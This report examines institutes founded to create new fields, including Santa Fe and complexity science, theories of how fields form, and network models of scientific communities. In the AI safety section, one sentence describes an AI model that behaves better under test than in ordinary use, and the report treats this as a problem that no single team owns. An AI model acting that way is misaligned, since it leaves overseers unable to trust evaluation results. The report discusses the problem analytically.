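# Research institutes that set out to found new interdisciplinary fields, from the Santa Fe Institute to AI safety

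## What makes a field, a school and an institute

Most research institutes work on an existing subject, but a few were founded to create one that belonged to no university department. *Complexity sciences*, by the sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni, recounts how a group of senior physicists from the Los Alamos National Laboratory and several American universities set up the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in 1984. They wanted a general science of complex systems, meaning large collections of interacting parts such as ecosystems, cities and markets. The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics had a similar aim for bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Founders of such institutes hope to create a field that will outlive the institute where it began, but they may instead end up with a circle of people who mostly teach, publish and cite one another.

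In an invented case, the factories of an old industrial city close and stop pumping groundwater, so the water table rises and floods cellars and tunnels. Hydrologists can model the water, engineers can seal a tunnel and lawyers can argue about who pays, but no department is responsible for the whole problem. A young researcher who took it up would have trouble naming a job to apply for. A donor offers to fund an institute for twenty years. If the plan works, people outside the institute will be studying rising groundwater in year twenty-one, whether or not the donor renews the funding. If it fails, the subject will end with the money or survive only among the institute's former staff.

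### Kinds of institute

A standalone institute has its own legal status, money and staff, while a hosted institute is part of a university, company or government body and is subject to its host's rules. A standalone institute can hire someone no university department would consider, but it usually can't award degrees, so it must rely on universities for students. A hosted institute can draw on its host's degrees and salaries, but the host can freeze its hiring or close it.

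A visiting institute has few permanent researchers and brings in outsiders for weeks or months at a time. The term describes staffing, so a visiting institute may be standalone or hosted. Most of the complexity institutes in Li Vigni's survey work this way, and some of their affiliates come for only a few weeks a year. Visitors keep their salaries, students and promotion prospects at their home institutions. This makes the arrangement cheap and lets methods spread quickly, but a visiting programme does not by itself create lasting jobs in the new subject.

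### Between a school and a discipline

A discipline has its own university departments, degrees and standard career. By the sociologist Jerry Jacobs's strict definition, a subject is a discipline only if a large number of colleges and universities have degree-granting departments in it. Björn Hammarfelt quotes this definition in his encyclopedia article on disciplines for the International Society for Knowledge Organization. Physics qualifies easily, but astronomy may not, because most universities fold it into another department.

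A discipline such as astronomy, which plainly needs no founding institute to sustain it, is too high a standard for judging what an institute has left behind. This report instead uses "field" to mean a body of research that trains newcomers, employs them and settles its disputes without depending on its founding institute. A field may be based partly in hospitals, companies or public agencies. At the other extreme is the self-contained school, a group with shared doctrines and methods whose members teach, publish and use their work mainly within their own circle. A school can still be large, rich and productive.

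Much research sits between the two, and sociologists have coined terms for it. Scott Frickel, who traced the rise of genetic toxicology in *Chemical consequences*, writes of "interdisciplines", or hybrid areas that deliberately keep their boundaries porous. In the late 1960s a small group of biologists began to fear that chemicals able to alter genes were a serious and perhaps global threat, and the science that grew from their campaign was shaped as much by environmental politics as by laboratory work. Interdisciplines, in Frickel's account as Li Vigni summarises it, are less stable than disciplines, have less institutional power and concentrate more on solving practical problems. Geneticists kept control of genetic toxicology, and its practitioners mostly rearranged existing knowledge from established fields. An interdiscipline can still be a field, with its own courses, laboratories and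 employers, even if it never fills a university department.

Li Vigni's own term, the "scientific platform", describes a looser meeting point where specialists ally for a time while keeping their home disciplines. Li Vigni developed it for complexity research, after interviews with 170 people, and argued that "interdiscipline" did not fit. Complexity research joined many specialties, whereas genetic toxicology had joined two. Its founders cared more for general theory than for practical problems, and its members seldom fought over territory. They came because they were often in a minority in their home disciplines and wanted allies, tools and money to take back. Li Vigni suspects that cognitive science and the social study of science and technology are platforms too, but says that only new fieldwork could settle this.

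Members of a school defend their work mainly to each other, while people who use a platform take their work back to their own disciplines. A geographer who learns a modelling technique on a platform, for example, has to defend it to other geographers, many of whom will not share its assumptions. The two are easily confused because both may consist of a few dozen people who meet in the same building every summer. One institute can contain both, with visitors who use it as a platform and resident staff who form a school.

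### Five tests of a lasting field

Sociologists do not agree on when a specialism becomes a discipline. Kreutzer (2025), in *Scientific Disciplines*, lists the usual signs (a communication network, a common literature, typical questions, accepted methods and a career structure) and grants that they give no exact threshold. The five tests below are this report's own set, adapted from accounts of disciplines to judge whether a body of research could continue without the institute that started it.

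1. People can train in the subject outside the founding institute.
2. People can find jobs in it elsewhere.
3. It has journals and societies that the institute does not run.
4. People beyond the research community use its results.
5. Its members disagree openly, with the founders as well as with each other.

In *L'institutionnalisation de la recherche en milieu universitaire et ses effets*, Gingras (1991) modelled how disciplines form inside universities and traced how the university itself changed at each stage. Drawing on Gingras and others, Li Vigni groups the marks of a discipline under education, institutions such as journals and societies, and support from the state, industry or the public. The East German scholars Martin Guntau and Hubert Laitko argued that a discipline's institutions exist chiefly to keep its activity going by renewing its capacity for research. Their chapter appeared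 in *World views and scientific discipline formation* (1991), edited by Woodward and Cohen.

Laitko had made the case for training a few years earlier, in a chapter of *Scientific Knowledge Socialized* (1988), edited by Hronszky, Feher and Dajka. New research groups often appear at the edges of science, and many dissolve again. Laitko argued that what seems to separate a discipline from these passing groups is standardised training for students, with textbooks, lecture courses and examinations. Training replaces people who retire and determines what the next generation will be able to do. The chapter reports on a programme of more than fifty case studies, but Laitko concedes that most of them underrated teaching, so the claim is a good argument more than a measured result. An institute that runs a summer school on its own premises, taught by its own staff, shows that people want to learn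 the subject, but not that anyone else can teach it.

A field also needs jobs for the people it trains. The sociologist Richard Whitley, whom Hammarfelt quotes, defined disciplines as units of labour market control, which determine who has the skills for which post. Stephen Turner's definition, in the same article, adds a real exchange of students between institutions that grant the same kind of degree. It matters which expertise an employer is hiring for. If a university hires a former fellow of the groundwater institute as a hydrologist, the post belongs to hydrology and will later go to another hydrologist. Li Vigni sees this pattern in the social study of science and technology, which has conferences and a busy literature, but whose students are hired for their sociology, anthropology or history.

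Journals and societies take longer to judge. Laitko observes that young disciplines usually begin within existing institutions and acquire their own later. A single founder may supply the first of these. Wilhelm Ostwald, for example, started a journal for physical chemistry that helped bring physical chemists together into a community. A journal under the founders' control is therefore not a bad sign after five years, but it is after twenty-five if no rival has appeared and the editorship has never left the founding institute. Li Vigni (2025), in *Computing complex systems*, finds that the institutes inspired by Santa Fe use more or less the same methods and house the same specialties, so the number of new institutes is also weak evidence of independence.

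Of the five tests, use beyond the research community is the weakest as a general rule. Dubois, in *Science as vocation?*, separates disciplines, which produce knowledge, from professions such as medicine and law, which apply it for clients, and cites the sociologist Rudolf Stichweh's point that a discipline's audience is other researchers. Much of pure mathematics would fail the test, though nobody would call it a school. The test is still useful here because institutes that set out to found fields nearly always promise practical results. A hospital committee or a water authority that relies on a method, and would pay for it from its own budget, gives a field support that no donor can withdraw.

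The criterion of open disagreement comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of a field as a place of competition. Li Vigni denies that complexity research is a field in this sense, because its researchers mostly collaborate against their home disciplines instead of competing with each other. Researchers may avoid disagreement because they fear the founders, or because nobody's career depends on who is right. In either case, the group lacks a way to find its own mistakes. The practical test is whether a researcher can reject a central claim of the founders and still publish, win grants and get hired in the subject.

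After fifteen years, the hypothetical groundwater institute passes on users and jobs. Water authorities in four countries use its flood maps and employ its former fellows in a new post called "rebound planner". But every planner learned the method at the institute's summer school, the director edits the only journal, and no critic of the central model has ever held a fellowship. If the donor leaves, the planners will carry on until they retire, and nobody will be ready to replace them. In another version, the institute closes in year ten, three universities teach the subject from competing textbooks, and their staff argue in two journals about whether the original model was any good. No city uses the work. This version passes on training, journals and disagreement, has a handful of academic jobs, and fails on users. It is a small field, but unlike the first version, it exists without its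 founding institute.

As the two versions suggest, the results form a profile and can't be added up into a score. They also depend on when the tests are applied, because disciplines emerge gradually and almost any institute will fail most of the tests at the start. Passing shows that a field exists, but showing that the institute caused it, rather than arriving as it was already forming, takes a different kind of evidence.

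### Influence without a field

Founders often point to the spread of their language. "Tipping point", "emergence" and "complex adaptive system" are now used far beyond the complexity institutes, and Li Vigni calls their cultural influence undeniable but denies that a common idiom amounts to a scientific field. An economist can write "tipping point" in a title without learning the mathematics, changing jobs or submitting the result to anyone who knows the subject. The word may even lose its connection to the method that gave it meaning. Joining a field requires years of training, staking a career on the subject and facing expert critics. A method can also become ordinary practice under another name, with its origin forgotten. Counting uses of a term can therefore overstate or understate how far a method has spread.

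A school may be worth having even if no field follows. It can keep an unpopular line of work going for a decade while the rest of the profession works on other things, and it can give a place to people whose interests fit no department. Some of them will take a method back to their own disciplines. Dubois notes that some scientific groups don't want to become permanent institutions and others can't, and that it would be hasty to infer a general decline of disciplines from this. A donor who wants one hard question answered may do better with twelve people who share assumptions and can start work immediately than with a field that spends its first years arguing about definitions.

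The risk is that outsiders mistake a school for a field. When ten experts who learned from the same teacher in the same building agree, they provide something closer to one independent opinion than to the roughly ten that separately trained experts would provide. A minister or judge who consults them has no easy way to tell which kind of agreement it is.

### Cross-cutting problems and AI safety

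The groundwater case is a cross-cutting problem, meaning one that touches several research teams or funding categories but is the main responsibility of none. A problem can draw on many subjects without being cross-cutting. Building a bridge takes physics, geology and materials science, but civil engineers are responsible for it. Difficulties arise when no field is responsible, and funding rules can make them worse. The German Research Foundation, Germany's leading research funder, sorts research into four broad groups with more than 200 subject areas. Kreutzer warns that such a classification can force proposals into existing topics and methods, and can leave reviewers judging work outside their own areas.

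AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, raises the question of what makes a field because some of its organisations set out to build a research community where university departments had none, and because many of its problems fall between teams. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, Luke Muehlhauser (2014) asked Frickel, a sociologist, who could put research on scientific movements to practical use. Frickel replied that the theory was still under development as a recipe for changing the scientific landscape. One problem that falls between teams is an AI model that behaves better under test than in ordinary use. The people who write the tests see a flaw in measurement. Those who train the model want to know which data taught it to tell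 the two situations apart, specialists in its internal workings look for the mechanism, and the staff who decide on its release need a verdict by a certain date. Even if each team does its part well, none of them is responsible for working out how far anyone should trust the test results.

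## Theories of how new fields form

An institute can help create a field only if it supplies something that was missing, and theorists disagree about what that is. A new subject may lack paid posts, prominent supporters, or a question that no other profession controls. It may also lose good ideas because its researchers abandon them too soon. Sociologists developed the first three explanations from historical cases, while the fourth comes from a mathematical model in the philosophy of science. None of these theorists set out to explain research institutes, so any prediction about an institute has to be inferred from their work.

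### Blocked careers

In *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (1966), the sociologists Ben-David and Collins asked why experimental psychology first became an occupation in Germany, when scholars in several countries already had the ideas it needed. They concluded that such ideas are fairly common but seldom develop into a science until people can build careers on them.

In Ben-David and Collins's theory of "role hybridisation", a new field starts to form when a prestigious subject trains more people than it has senior posts for, while a less prestigious neighbouring subject has vacancies. Some of the blocked researchers move across. To keep the standing of their old subject, they apply its methods to the neighbouring subject's questions. If students copy this combination, it becomes an occupation with its own name, and its members have their jobs to defend as well as their theory.

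In Germany, the prestigious subject was physiology and the neighbouring one was philosophy. By the 1870s, fairly young men held most of the chairs in physiology. Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist, spent many years in junior posts before taking a chair in philosophy, and in 1879 he set up a laboratory at Leipzig. He called the new science "physiological psychology". The philosopher John Greenwood explains that Wundt meant psychologists should adopt the experimental methods that had worked so well for German physiologists, not that physiology could account for everything in the mind.

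Ben-David and Collins compared Germany with France, Britain and the United States, looking for three conditions. Philosophy and physiology both had to have paid academic careers, and philosophy had to have jobs that were easier to get but lower scientific standing. Only Germany met all three. In Britain, amateurs did much of the relevant work and had no academic careers that could be blocked. Eminent French scholars could pursue almost any subject from secure positions, so they had little reason to invent a new role. The United States contributed little at first, but Americans who had studied in Germany brought the new role back to fast-growing universities.

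Four countries are a small sample, and even Germany fits only partly, because the Leipzig laboratory did not make psychology an independent discipline in German universities. Kusch recounts in *Psychologism* (1995) that experimental psychology developed inside philosophy departments, where psychologists held philosophy posts and "pure" philosophers fought them for status and institutional power. In 1913 a group of these philosophers petitioned against giving more philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. Kusch calls this reaction "role purification".

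If Ben-David and Collins are right, job vacancies outside an institute matter more than its own fellowships. Suppose hydrology has too many young researchers and schools of urban planning are short of staff. The hypothetical institute for rising groundwater could retrain the hydrologists and help them get jobs in planning schools, although some might have moved there anyway. If the planning schools aren't hiring, the fellows will stay until the money ends and then return to hydrology with a gap in their research record to explain. Li Vigni describes a similar risk in complexity research, where scientists with unusual careers may find a temporary position at an institute and then struggle to get a permanent job elsewhere.

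### Well-placed dissidents

Frickel and fellow sociologist Neil Gross gave a more political account in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005). They borrowed from research on social movements such as protest campaigns. They defined a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other researchers. Their theory has four propositions, each of which holds only if other things are equal.

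A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main direction of their field. A prize-winning professor with a secure post risks less by dissenting than a doctoral student does, and is harder for colleagues to ignore. An institute can't create such researchers, but it can give them a place to meet and a common name. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute are an example. Li Vigni reports that they deliberately used their reputations to make complexity look respectable, and they raised the first grants through people they knew.

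**Resources.** Movements do better when they have access to jobs, prestige and organisational support. A standalone institute can help most here because it can hire freely. Its reputation can also help a young researcher whose discipline does not yet recognise the work. However, the movement still needs employers elsewhere.

**Places to recruit.** Members of a new field need regular contact with potential recruits. Frickel and Gross call the settings for this, such as laboratories, conferences and graduate programmes, "micromobilization contexts". An institute that can't award degrees is at a serious disadvantage, because a summer school gives it only a few weeks with recruits, while a university department has them for years, at the age when they are choosing what to work on.

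**Framing.** Members must connect their ideas to the concerns of the researchers they hope to persuade. The groundwater researchers might talk to engineers about cracked tunnels and to lawyers about liability. An institute can help by working out a shared description of the problem and publishing it widely. But if the description is too vague, it may spread as widely as "tipping point" without bringing in recruits.

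These propositions seem to contradict Ben-David and Collins, who gave the leading role to people with stalled careers. Both accounts can be true if founders and recruits are different people. Santa Fe had Nobel laureates among its early supporters, while most of the specialties that joined were marginal in their own disciplines. Wundt fits both accounts in part, because he had poor career prospects but worked in a subject of high standing.

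Frickel and Gross regard movements as temporary. Some collapse, and others succeed so well that their programme becomes ordinary research and no longer needs a campaign. By that standard, even a famous institute has not finished its work if its staff are still campaigning for recognition after thirty years.

Researchers can test the theory because they can measure social ties and working conditions, if only crudely. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, treats the theory as a good example of explanation by social mechanisms. Such an explanation can show how a movement grew without showing how much of each ingredient it needed, so it would be little help to a donor choosing between funding two professorships and funding ten years of summer schools.

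### Questions that a profession leaves open

A new group can also grow because an established one has left work undone. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how occupations such as medicine, law and the clergy compete for control of tasks. His central concept is jurisdiction, a profession's recognised right to decide a class of questions. Professions seek this recognition from several audiences, including the legal system, the public and the people they work alongside, and may win it from one without the others.

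To hold a jurisdiction, meaning control over a kind of work, the members of a profession must be able to classify a problem, reason about it and treat it. Academic knowledge supports all three tasks by supplying general principles that they can extend to new cases. Because control is largely exclusive, when one profession gains or loses work, its neighbours are affected. New technology or organisations can create tasks that no profession controls, and an established profession can neglect old ones. Either change leaves a vacancy that a group with a convincing general account of the problem has a chance to fill.

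One of Abbott's case histories is about who helped people with personal problems in the United States from about 1850. People had often taken their grief and worries to the clergy, who offered comfort but had no specialised theory of what was wrong. Neurologists supplied such a theory when they began to treat "nervousness" as a medical condition. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists then developed their own explanations and treatments, and Abbott ends the chapter with the clergy's "surrender".

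A newcomer may win full control of the work, share it, accept a subordinate position or only advise the profession in charge. Advising is probably the easiest of these for a standalone institute, which can publish a method and train people to use it but can't make a court or a hospital rely on either. Abbott's theory implies that an institute will do best when the established profession doesn't want to take on the question and somebody outside research needs an answer. The founders of bioethics had such an opening because American medicine had neglected ethics.

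An established profession can also fill the vacancy later. If civil engineers decided in the groundwater institute's eighth year that rising water was an engineering problem, they would already have the licences, the insurers and the trust of city councils. The institute's research might survive under their control without its "rebound planners". A question may also be vacant because nobody will pay for the answer or because nobody knows how to find one, so claiming it is not enough to make an institute useful.

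Abbott was writing about occupations with clients, so his theory may not fit academic research as well. *The system of professions*, a review of the book after thirty years, found it well suited to information work, a loosely defined area that keeps changing. Sociology is harder to fit to the theory, because it has departments, degrees and journals almost everywhere, which shows that a subject can become a discipline without controlling any class of practical questions. *Ajurisdiction*, an article that builds on Abbott's work, traces the fragmentation of sociology to the absence of professional responsibility. If the article is right, members of such a discipline have less to hold them together.

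### Who hears which results

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked how much researchers should know about one another's results. He used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal in which each researcher chooses between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Researchers try whichever method they think is better, then see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Work on the old method reveals nothing about the new one, so if the new one is better but everyone goes back to the old one, they will never discover their mistake.

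The researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let p be the probability that a researcher gives to the new method being better. Let a be the chance of the observed result if the new method is better, and b the chance of the same result if it is worse. The researcher's new belief is:

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If the answer is above one half, the researcher tries the new method in the next round.

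In Zollman's example, four medical researchers are considering a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. Only C and D think so at the start, so only they test it. Both get unlucky results, each with a probability of 0.4 if the treatment was better and 0.6 if it was worse. D initially puts the probability that the treatment is better at 0.66, and her own result lowers it to 0.66 × 0.4 / (0.66 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.6), or about 0.56. If she also hears about C's result, the same calculation lowers it to 0.46.

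| Researcher | Starting belief | Treatment tried | Belief after own result only | Belief after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.56 | 0.46 |

When all four share everything, they all end up below one half and permanently abandon the better treatment. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D doesn't hear from C, she keeps experimenting. Her next experiment has a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment, which would take her back to 0.66, and she could later persuade the others with her results.

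Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. In a "cycle", each researcher is linked to two neighbours. A "wheel" is a cycle in which one member is also linked to everyone else, and in a "complete" network everyone is linked to everyone. The cycle settled on the better method most often but took the longest. The complete network was the fastest and least reliable, and the wheel was in between on both counts. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six, the proportion of possible links present predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape, and networks with fewer links succeeded more often.

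Sparse networks are slow because good results spread through them as slowly as bad ones. They are more often right because a run of unlucky results reaches only a few researchers, and the rest keep testing. Zollman looked at moments when only one of six researchers was still using the new method. In the complete network, that researcher was almost three times as likely to give up by the next round as in the most reliable network. Sparse networks have this advantage only if the new method is better. If the old one is better, every network eventually returns to it, and the links affect only how long that takes.

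Bala and Goyal modelled an endless line of researchers who see only their immediate neighbours' results. Such a group is certain to find the better method, but if everybody also sees the results of a few researchers, called the "royal family", the group may settle permanently on a worse one. A founding institute whose papers every newcomer reads looks somewhat like a royal family. But Zollman found that unequal links did not predict failure in small networks, so the problem seems to be having many links, whether or not they run through a centre.

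A standalone institute could therefore help by having few links to the established profession, since its staff could go on testing an idea that others had dropped. But if it gathered everybody interested in the idea into one building, they would form a complete network, and they could all stop after a single bad year. If the institute had no outside links, even its correct results would never reach anyone else, and it would become a self-contained school.

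### How far the network result extends

The benefit of sparse links is less general than Zollman thought. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated his simulations under a much wider range of conditions. Zollman had set the success rates at 0.5 for the old method and 0.501 for the new one, a gap so small that a batch of 1,000 trials makes the better method look worse almost half the time. In groups of ten, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method's rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525 and above.

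Larger groups also gained less from having fewer links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Smaller batches of data increased the cycle's advantage in accuracy. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the result reverse in this model, but they concluded that fewer links help only when the group is small, data are scarce and the rival methods are hard to tell apart.

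New fields often have few researchers, little evidence and several approaches that nobody can yet rank, so the narrower result could still matter to an institute's founders. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows which real communities the model represents. They also suggest that, rather than keeping people uninformed, it would be better for some researchers to persist with a method that looks less promising, or for the whole group to demand more data before dropping it. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse, complete networks can do better than cycles. The 2016 preprint of Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner's *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* called reducing links "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published abstract is milder and leaves the phrase out.

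Later models support the search for other remedies. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compared the effects of network density, community size, the strength of initial beliefs, learning methods and weak ties. Cutting links was only one way to improve accuracy, and the gains often required a lot of resources. In the economic model of Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's *Experimentation in Networks*, people learned most in the long run when links were sparse but were best off overall at an intermediate density. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) proves that either a sparse or a fully connected network can be best, depending on the information its members receive.

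The idea that has held up best is that keeping different approaches going helps while a problem is hard. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews the research since the original paper and agrees that this diversity hardly matters on easy problems. In several laboratory experiments, groups searching for good solutions to a puzzle sometimes did better when their information was limited. Zollman warns that the same measures delay agreement and that some can split a community into hostile camps. An institute's director could instead fund two rival teams and let them read each other's results.

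### Predictions for a standalone institute

| Theory | When a field forms | What an institute can best supply | When the institute is likely to fail or leave only a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and Collins | Blocked researchers take their methods into a subject with vacancies | Retraining, and help into posts elsewhere | No outside employer wants the combination |
| Frickel and Gross | Prominent dissidents find resources, recruits and a persuasive way to present their ideas | Early jobs, a shared name and places to meet | The founders retire before universities train successors |
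| Abbott | A profession leaves questions open, and outsiders accept a new group's answers | A general method for dealing with the vacant questions | Nobody relies on the answers, or an established profession takes the questions back |
| Zollman, as qualified by Rosenstock and colleagues | Researchers test a promising method for long enough to judge it | Protection for rival approaches to a hard problem | Everyone inside agrees too early, or the results never reach outsiders |

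The predictions are compatible, which makes them hard to test on a single case. Anyone who knows how a field turned out can usually find a blocked career, an influential founder or a neglected question in its history. Fields that failed to form may have had all of these too, but fewer people write their histories. Frickel and Gross included unsuccessful movements, but as illustrations of their argument, which can't show how often the same conditions lead to success. Zollman could simulate the same group thousands of times and change only the links between its members, but these simulated scientists just followed simple rules for choosing between two methods.

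Theory alone can't establish whether an institute made a difference. If planning schools are hiring, senior hydrologists are complaining and engineers have no interest in wet cellars, research on rising groundwater may grow even if no donor funds an institute. To find out what an institute added, someone would have to compare subjects that had similar opportunities to grow, some with an institute and some without.

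## The Santa Fe Institute and complexity science

The Santa Fe Institute is a good first case because its founders left detailed plans, and Li Vigni has studied its archives and interviewed its scientists. The founders wanted a degree-granting university with laboratories and forty professorships. As of 2026, the institute has ten resident faculty, awards no degrees and has no laboratories, but it has inspired several dozen other centres around the world.

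### Choosing a subject

The idea came from George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later became a senior scientist at Los Alamos. In the early 1980s, Cowan sat on the White House Science Council, which advised President Reagan. Dillon (2001), in *Review of the Santa Fe Institute*, reports that the council's eminent specialists often struggled with the broad problems they had to discuss. Dillon's account is a friendly one because it draws on a week's visit and interviews with seven researchers and five administrators, nearly all of whom were content with the institute.

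In 1982 Cowan began holding weekly meetings with other senior Los Alamos scientists. They came to favour an institute that would award PhDs and have no departments, according to German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own history of its early years. David Pines, a physicist from the University of Illinois, joined in 1983 and soon brought in Murray Gell-Mann, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics.

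The founders could not agree on what the institute should study. According to Li Vigni, they agreed only that they wanted to use computers to bring disciplines together. Some wanted to work on artificial intelligence, others on cognitive science or the life sciences. Nicholas Metropolis, who had supervised the building of the first computer at Los Alamos, proposed computer science. Gell-Mann found these proposals too narrow, and told Dillon that the aim had been a synthesis as grand as plate tectonics or biological evolution.

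The physicist Herbert Anderson suggested that the founders invite the best scientists they could find and ask what interested them. The MacArthur and Carnegie foundations gave $50,000 for two workshops in the autumn of 1984. About 90% of those invited accepted, and some 60 people came. By Dillon's account, several speakers returned to the theme of how simple elements give rise to behaviour that is hard to predict from the elements themselves. The founders called this "complexity" and left the word's meaning open so that many subjects would fit.

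The vagueness helped with recruitment and fundraising, because researchers from almost any discipline could attend a workshop or join a grant application without giving up their own definition. It also meant the institute started with a name and distinguished supporters but no agreed question.

### Large plans and small budgets

The founders' estimates of what they needed ranged from $100 million to $300 million. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) cites a founding document that set the target at $230 million. The document allotted $80 million to forty professorships, $60 million to a hundred scientists, and $20 million to laboratories, offices and seminars. The institute's total budget for 1985 was $83,000.

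The first large grant came from the US Department of Energy, whose head of research knew Cowan and arranged $250,000 a year for four years. Erich Bloch, the director of the National Science Foundation, was undecided until a dinner at Pines's house, where a former governor of New Mexico asked how an agency could support anything new if experts reviewed only proposals from their own fields. Bloch then matched the grant.

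The third large funder was the bank Citicorp. It had lost heavily on investments in Latin America, and John Reed, who was about to become its chief executive, wanted to know why its economists hadn't foreseen the losses. Reed paid for a two-week workshop in 1987 for ten economists and ten scientists associated with the institute. Dillon writes that after almost every economist's talk, the physicists attacked the assumption that markets settle into equilibrium. Reed then committed $1 million over four years to an economics programme under W. Brian Arthur, who became the institute's first resident fellow.

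These sums could pay for workshops and a small staff, but not a university. Pines told German that the founders formally gave up the original plan only after 1991, when it was plainly hopeless. They had also tried to set up permanent research networks on topics such as theoretical immunology and protein structure, but none became established.

The founders ended up with an institute made up mostly of visitors. In 1995 it had six full-time researchers in Santa Fe and 50 "external faculty" who worked elsewhere. It offered no tenure, and most residents left after a few years. Its main tool was the "integrative workshop", in which two or three dozen people met for one or two weeks. Everyone gave a talk, and the group then looked for links between the talks. A summer school began in 1988 and had taught more than a thousand students by 2010. Some external professors, including Ricard Solé in Barcelona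 and Michel Morvan in Lyon, directed similar centres at home.

Physicists had the most influence in these exchanges. In 1993 the archaeologist George Gumerman complained to Gell-Mann about the assumption that archaeologists would improve by learning about complexity from the institute's experts, and wondered whether those experts were interested in what archaeologists already knew about it. Solé, who had trained in both physics and biology, told Dillon that physics had been very useful in biological problems but that biology had hardly changed how he did physics.

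### Why the institute has no laboratories

The founders intended to do experiments as well as theory. Their articles of incorporation provided for laboratories, and Gell-Mann contrasted the plan with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had none. But almost none of the centres modelled on Santa Fe has instruments for experiments in physics, chemistry or biology. Historians have usually attributed this to the spread of computers, while complexity scientists have usually attributed it to the nature of their subject, since many of the equations are too hard to solve by hand. Li Vigni objects that other researchers study cities and ecosystems through surveys, fieldwork and experiments.

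Li Vigni gives three other reasons. Most of the founders were physicists used to working with mathematical models and simulations. They also raised too little money to equip laboratories, and they had a dispute with their neighbours.

In 1993 the institute wanted to buy a large house in the hills outside Santa Fe. Local residents wrote to the newspapers about traffic, the loss of green space, and who might buy the property if the institute ran out of money. The city approved the purchase but banned student dormitories and laboratories. Vice president Bruce Abell assured the zoning board that the institute's scientists experimented only "on whiteboards and computers". The institute moved in the following year.

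Money probably mattered more than the neighbours. Daniel Stein, one of the institute's early postdoctoral researchers, told Li Vigni that an experimental programme would have cost far more than the founders could raise, and that buying the house only ended the debate. With $230 million they would have built a campus elsewhere. The dispute made a limit set by lack of funds legally binding, so later presidents who wanted experiments had to arrange them at other institutions.

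The institute was easy to copy because it had no laboratories. In 2019 and 2020 it spent between $220,000 and $250,000 a year on technology, or about 2% of its budget. A university that wanted a complexity centre needed only offices, computers and a few permanent staff.

### The general theory and John Horgan's critique

Until the mid-1990s the institute's central project was a general theory of "complex adaptive systems", systems that adjust to their surroundings, such as immune systems and economies. The computer scientist John Holland argued in a lecture that the same principles govern all of them and could help with problems as different as AIDS, trade balances and computer viruses. The science journalist Horgan (1995) found in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, an article for *Scientific American*, that even some of the institute's own scientists did not share this hope.

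One of several candidates for a general principle was "the edge of chaos", which Christopher Langton and Norman Packard proposed after experiments with cellular automata. These are grids of cells that change state by fixed rules based on the states of their neighbours. Some rules make the grid settle into a repeating pattern, and others produce noise. Langton and Packard concluded that a grid stores and processes information best when its rules fall in the narrow zone between the two. Supporters suggested that living things and markets occupy a similar zone.

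The physicist Per Bak proposed "self-organised criticality", using a sandpile as a model. As grains fall on the pile, it settles into a state in which the next grain may cause an avalanche of any size. The frequency of avalanches of size s is proportional to s⁻ᵃ, where a is a constant. If a is 2, an avalanche ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. Earthquakes, stock-market swings and extinctions show roughly the same pattern, and Bak inferred that one theory should explain them all. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, used simulations to argue that a varied enough mixture of chemicals will start to produce its own catalysts, which would make the origin of life close to inevitable.

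Horgan's first objection was that nobody could say what complexity was. The physicist Seth Lloyd had listed at least 31 definitions. One measures the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Random typing has no pattern to shorten its description, so by this definition a text typed by monkeys is more complex than *Finnegans Wake*.

A more serious objection was that different processes can produce similar patterns. Simple rules in a computer can produce very complicated patterns, but this doesn't show that simple rules lie behind many of the complicated patterns in the world, an inference that seemed to underlie the whole field. Horgan noted that a bell curve describes both intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies, but few scientists would look for a common cause. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist on the institute's board,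 complained that too many colleagues took a simulation seriously because it was "reminiscent" of something in nature.

Tests of the candidate theories produced mixed results at best. Sidney Nagel and colleagues at the University of Chicago found that the sandpiles in their experiments tended to switch between stillness and large avalanches, without the range of sizes that Bak predicted. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, who both worked at the institute, found no support for the edge of chaos in their own experiments with cellular automata. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had twice spent a week at the institute, called artificial life, Langton's attempt to create living things in software, "basically a fact-free science".

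Horgan also cited the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who had argued that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system true, because knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. This is his weakest argument, since it applies equally to weather forecasters, who can't prove their models true but can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. Maynard Smith's complaint was more damaging because it implied that Santa Fe's modellers seldom made such comparisons.

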